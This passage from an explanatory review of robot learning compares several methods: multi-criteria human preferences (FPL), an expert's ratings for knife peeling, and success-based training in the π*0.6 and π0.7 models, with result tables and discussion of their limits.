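Training on a single overall preference still worked poorly with more labels. For the toast task, people gave 1,492 overall preferences, about as many as the labels FPL used, but the robot succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Matching FPL's number of labels was impractical for the shorts task, but the researchers still spent more time collecting overall preferences than they had spent on FPL's labels.

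### A smaller lead in simulation

The simulated tests also included a method that learns only from success or failure and the time taken, and one that averaged FPL's rewards to set how strongly to imitate each attempt. In the first task, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct containers without dropping them. In the second, it had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, and the researchers then set the same policy to use the left-hand peg. The peg scores amount to the number of successes per 300 time steps, so they rise with both speed and reliability. Each result is the average of three training runs, given with its standard error.

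| Method | Bread and can, success | Right peg | Left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPL | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.01 | 1.24 ± 0.01 |
| One preference, extra labels | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| One preference, same pairs | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.01 |
| Imitation weighted by FPL's average reward | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Success and time only | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
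| Imitating demonstrations and successes | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Imitating demonstrations only | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |

On the bread and can task, FPL's lead over a single preference with extra labels is within the margin of error. Both methods did far better than learning from success alone, so having preferences mattered much more here than splitting them into criteria. How the policy used the reward also mattered, since the weighted method had the same kind of reward model as FPL but succeeded only 18% of the time.

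The peg task shows more clearly how separate criteria let a policy combine qualities that never occurred together in the data. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for the right peg and high speed, FPL's policy took 253 steps, fewer than any right-peg demonstration.

FPL's advantage here was speed, not choosing the right peg. The policy trained on one preference with extra labels also put the nut on the requested peg in 95 and 96% of attempts, but it took about 390 steps. Torne and colleagues nevertheless write that only FPL performed well on both pegs. In simulation, the reward model had a separate output for each of a few fixed criteria, so these results don't test whether it can handle criteria in people's own words.

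### What people wrote about the toast

For the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of attempts, or about five per pair. They used 41 labels, many of which meant the same thing. The researchers sorted the labels into six topics and trained the policy on five criteria: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

People gave each label about 50% faster than an overall verdict, because they watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. The appendix gives the speed-up as 1.85 times. At that rate, five labels on one pair take about 2.7 times as long as a single verdict, so the saving depends on the extra labels being useful.

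People named their own criteria for only one of the four real tasks, the toast, and the researchers fixed the list in advance for the other three. The results on all four tasks support judging criteria separately, but only the toast task provides evidence for letting people choose them.

Torne and colleagues acknowledge that collecting preferences costs more than training without human labels. Someone also has to choose suitable target scores when the robot is in use. The policy handles only the criteria it was trained on, so it will need retraining if a user begins to care about noise, for example. ReCouPLe also attaches words to comparisons, but it uses them to improve a single reward, so its users can't ask for more of one quality and less of another.

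### Peeling with a knife, from one expert's ratings

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, also trained a robot arm to do a job well, not just finish it. A good peel is long, thin and even, so the robot has to control the force of the blade precisely. Their expert rated individual attempts instead of choosing between two.

A person first steered a seven-jointed Kinova arm through 50 peeling strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. The arm carried a knife, two cameras and a force sensor, and a policy learned to imitate the strokes. One expert then sorted each short segment of the recordings into one of six thickness categories and scored each whole stroke from 0 to 9, where 4 meant a short, thick peel and 9 a long, thin one.

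Lookup tables turned both ratings into values between 0 and 1. For apples, the reward was

reward = 0.85 × thickness value + 0.15 × overall value.

A segment of ideal thickness (1.0) in a short, thick peel (0.4) therefore earns 0.91. An excessively thick segment earns 0, however good the rest of the peel is.

A reward model learned to predict these numbers from the robot's sensor readings and actions. Since each label is a number, training minimised the squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. On recordings not used in training, the model ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's ratings.

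The researchers then froze the imitation policy and trained a small second network to correct it. The robot carries out the sum of the two outputs:

final action = proposed action + correction.

The correction network learns the difference between what the person did in a demonstration and what the frozen policy would have done. Each moment is weighted in proportion to exp(β × reward), so moments with a higher reward count for more. If β were 2, a moment with a reward of 1 would count about four times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. Another term keeps the corrections small so that the robot doesn't lose the basic skill. All of this training used existing recordings, so the robot did not have to practise on more fruit.

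The table shows success rates over ten trials for each kind of produce, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Produce | Training data | Success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber, apple and potato, each | The same kind of produce | 100% | 72–100% |
| Pear | Apples | 90% | 60–98% |
| Daikon radish | Potatoes | 80% | 49–94% |
| Zucchini | Cucumbers | 50% | 24–76% |

These figures come from the November 2026 revision. The project page for *How to Peel with a Knife* still gives the earlier claim of over 90% success on unfamiliar produce. A peel counted as a success if it scored above 3, so even short, thick peels passed.

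The evidence that the ratings helped is weaker, because the researchers compared the policies before and after correction over only five trials each. On apples, successes rose from three to five, or from 60% (interval 23–88%) to 100% (57–100%), which is the improvement of "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. On potatoes, they rose from four to five, or from 80% to 100%. Average quality scores rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes, which suggests that the peels improved more than the success counts show. The researchers report no such gain for cucumbers, where 50 demonstrations were already enough for a 100% success rate.

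Both kinds of rating seem necessary. The corrected policy succeeded on 40% of apples with thickness ratings alone and on none with overall scores alone. Both results were worse than plain imitation's.

Ratings suit peeling better than they suit most tasks. People usually struggle to rate every clip on the same scale, but here one expert followed a written scheme based on visible properties such as length and thickness. The ratings also showed which part of a stroke was too thick, which comparing two whole strokes would not have done. But training and testing used the same scheme, so the results show only that the robot met this standard, not that other cooks would prefer its peels. Lin and colleagues leave disagreement between people to future work and suggest that learning from rankings might match human judgement better.

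### π*0.6 and learning from success

In both of these projects, people judged how well the robot had done the job. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler label, which was whether each attempt had succeeded. The team, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes.

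The reward is −1 for every step until the robot finishes and 0 for the last step of a success. A failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The robot therefore learns to succeed quickly. A second network predicts how many steps remain, and changes in its prediction show which actions helped. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its advantage over that stretch is +20.

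The training program labels each action in the prompt as having a positive advantage if its advantage is above a threshold, and a negative one otherwise. It labels all human corrections as positive. When the robot is in use, the prompt always includes the positive label. FPL conditions its policy in much the same way, but on several scores that come from human comparisons.

Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and handling a mixed set of laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the mixed laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These tasks are closer to commercial use than putting toast on a plate in a laboratory.

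A success label can also convey a preference if someone builds it into the definition of success. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. But a failure label doesn't show whether the collar was wrong or the robot ran out of time. To measure success, raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality. The researchers merged these judgements into one label, whereas FPL keeps such ratings separate.

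It is not yet clear which approach works better on a large scale. In simulation, FPL scored 0.84 on the bread and can, while the method based on success and time scored 0.17. That version of the method followed the training recipe of Amin and colleagues but used small networks trained from scratch, and Torne and colleagues did not test it on the real arm. A success label is also quicker to give than a comparison, because the person labeling watches only one video.

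### How much preference data the leading models use

A later model from the same company uses more human judgement. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that people rated the quality of training attempts from 1 to 5 and marked where the robot had made mistakes. These labels went into the prompt during training, along with the length of each attempt as a measure of speed, so an operator can ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The principle is the same as FPL's, but the labels are ratings of single attempts. One number has to cover everything that makes an attempt good, so a 2 could mean a crooked shirt or rough handling.

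These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them when asked for good work. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its single model matched the success rates of separate models trained by practice on laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. Part of its training data came from those models' own practice, so the result doesn't show that quality ratings can replace learning from success.

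Demonstrations are still the main source of data. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* described them as the primary data for large robot models in general. A year later, Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* reported that robotics laboratories were collecting more demonstrations for the first stage of training and relying on human corrections for the second, while reinforcement learning remained the main unsolved problem. These accounts are not fully independent, because Vedder worked on π0.7 with Ai and colleagues. Companies also may not publish everything they do.

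On this evidence, human preferences play a limited part in the leading models, mainly through which demonstrations people give, when they step in to correct the robot and how they rate its attempts. Asking people to choose between two attempts is still mostly a research method, often used to adjust a policy already trained on demonstrations. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) used comparisons of single images to make a simulated robot stack blocks more neatly, reducing their average misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees. In October 2026, *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* reported real-robot tests in which preferences carried over from picking and placing to pushing, and from air hockey to billiards.

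Human effort is one obstacle to wider use. Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and expects most of the improvement to come from practice in simulations built from real scenes. The same objection applies to FPL, which needed 239 to 325 compared pairs for each real task. Automatic comparisons like those behind *Robometer* avoid much of this work, but preferences about hygiene or careful handling would still have to come from people.
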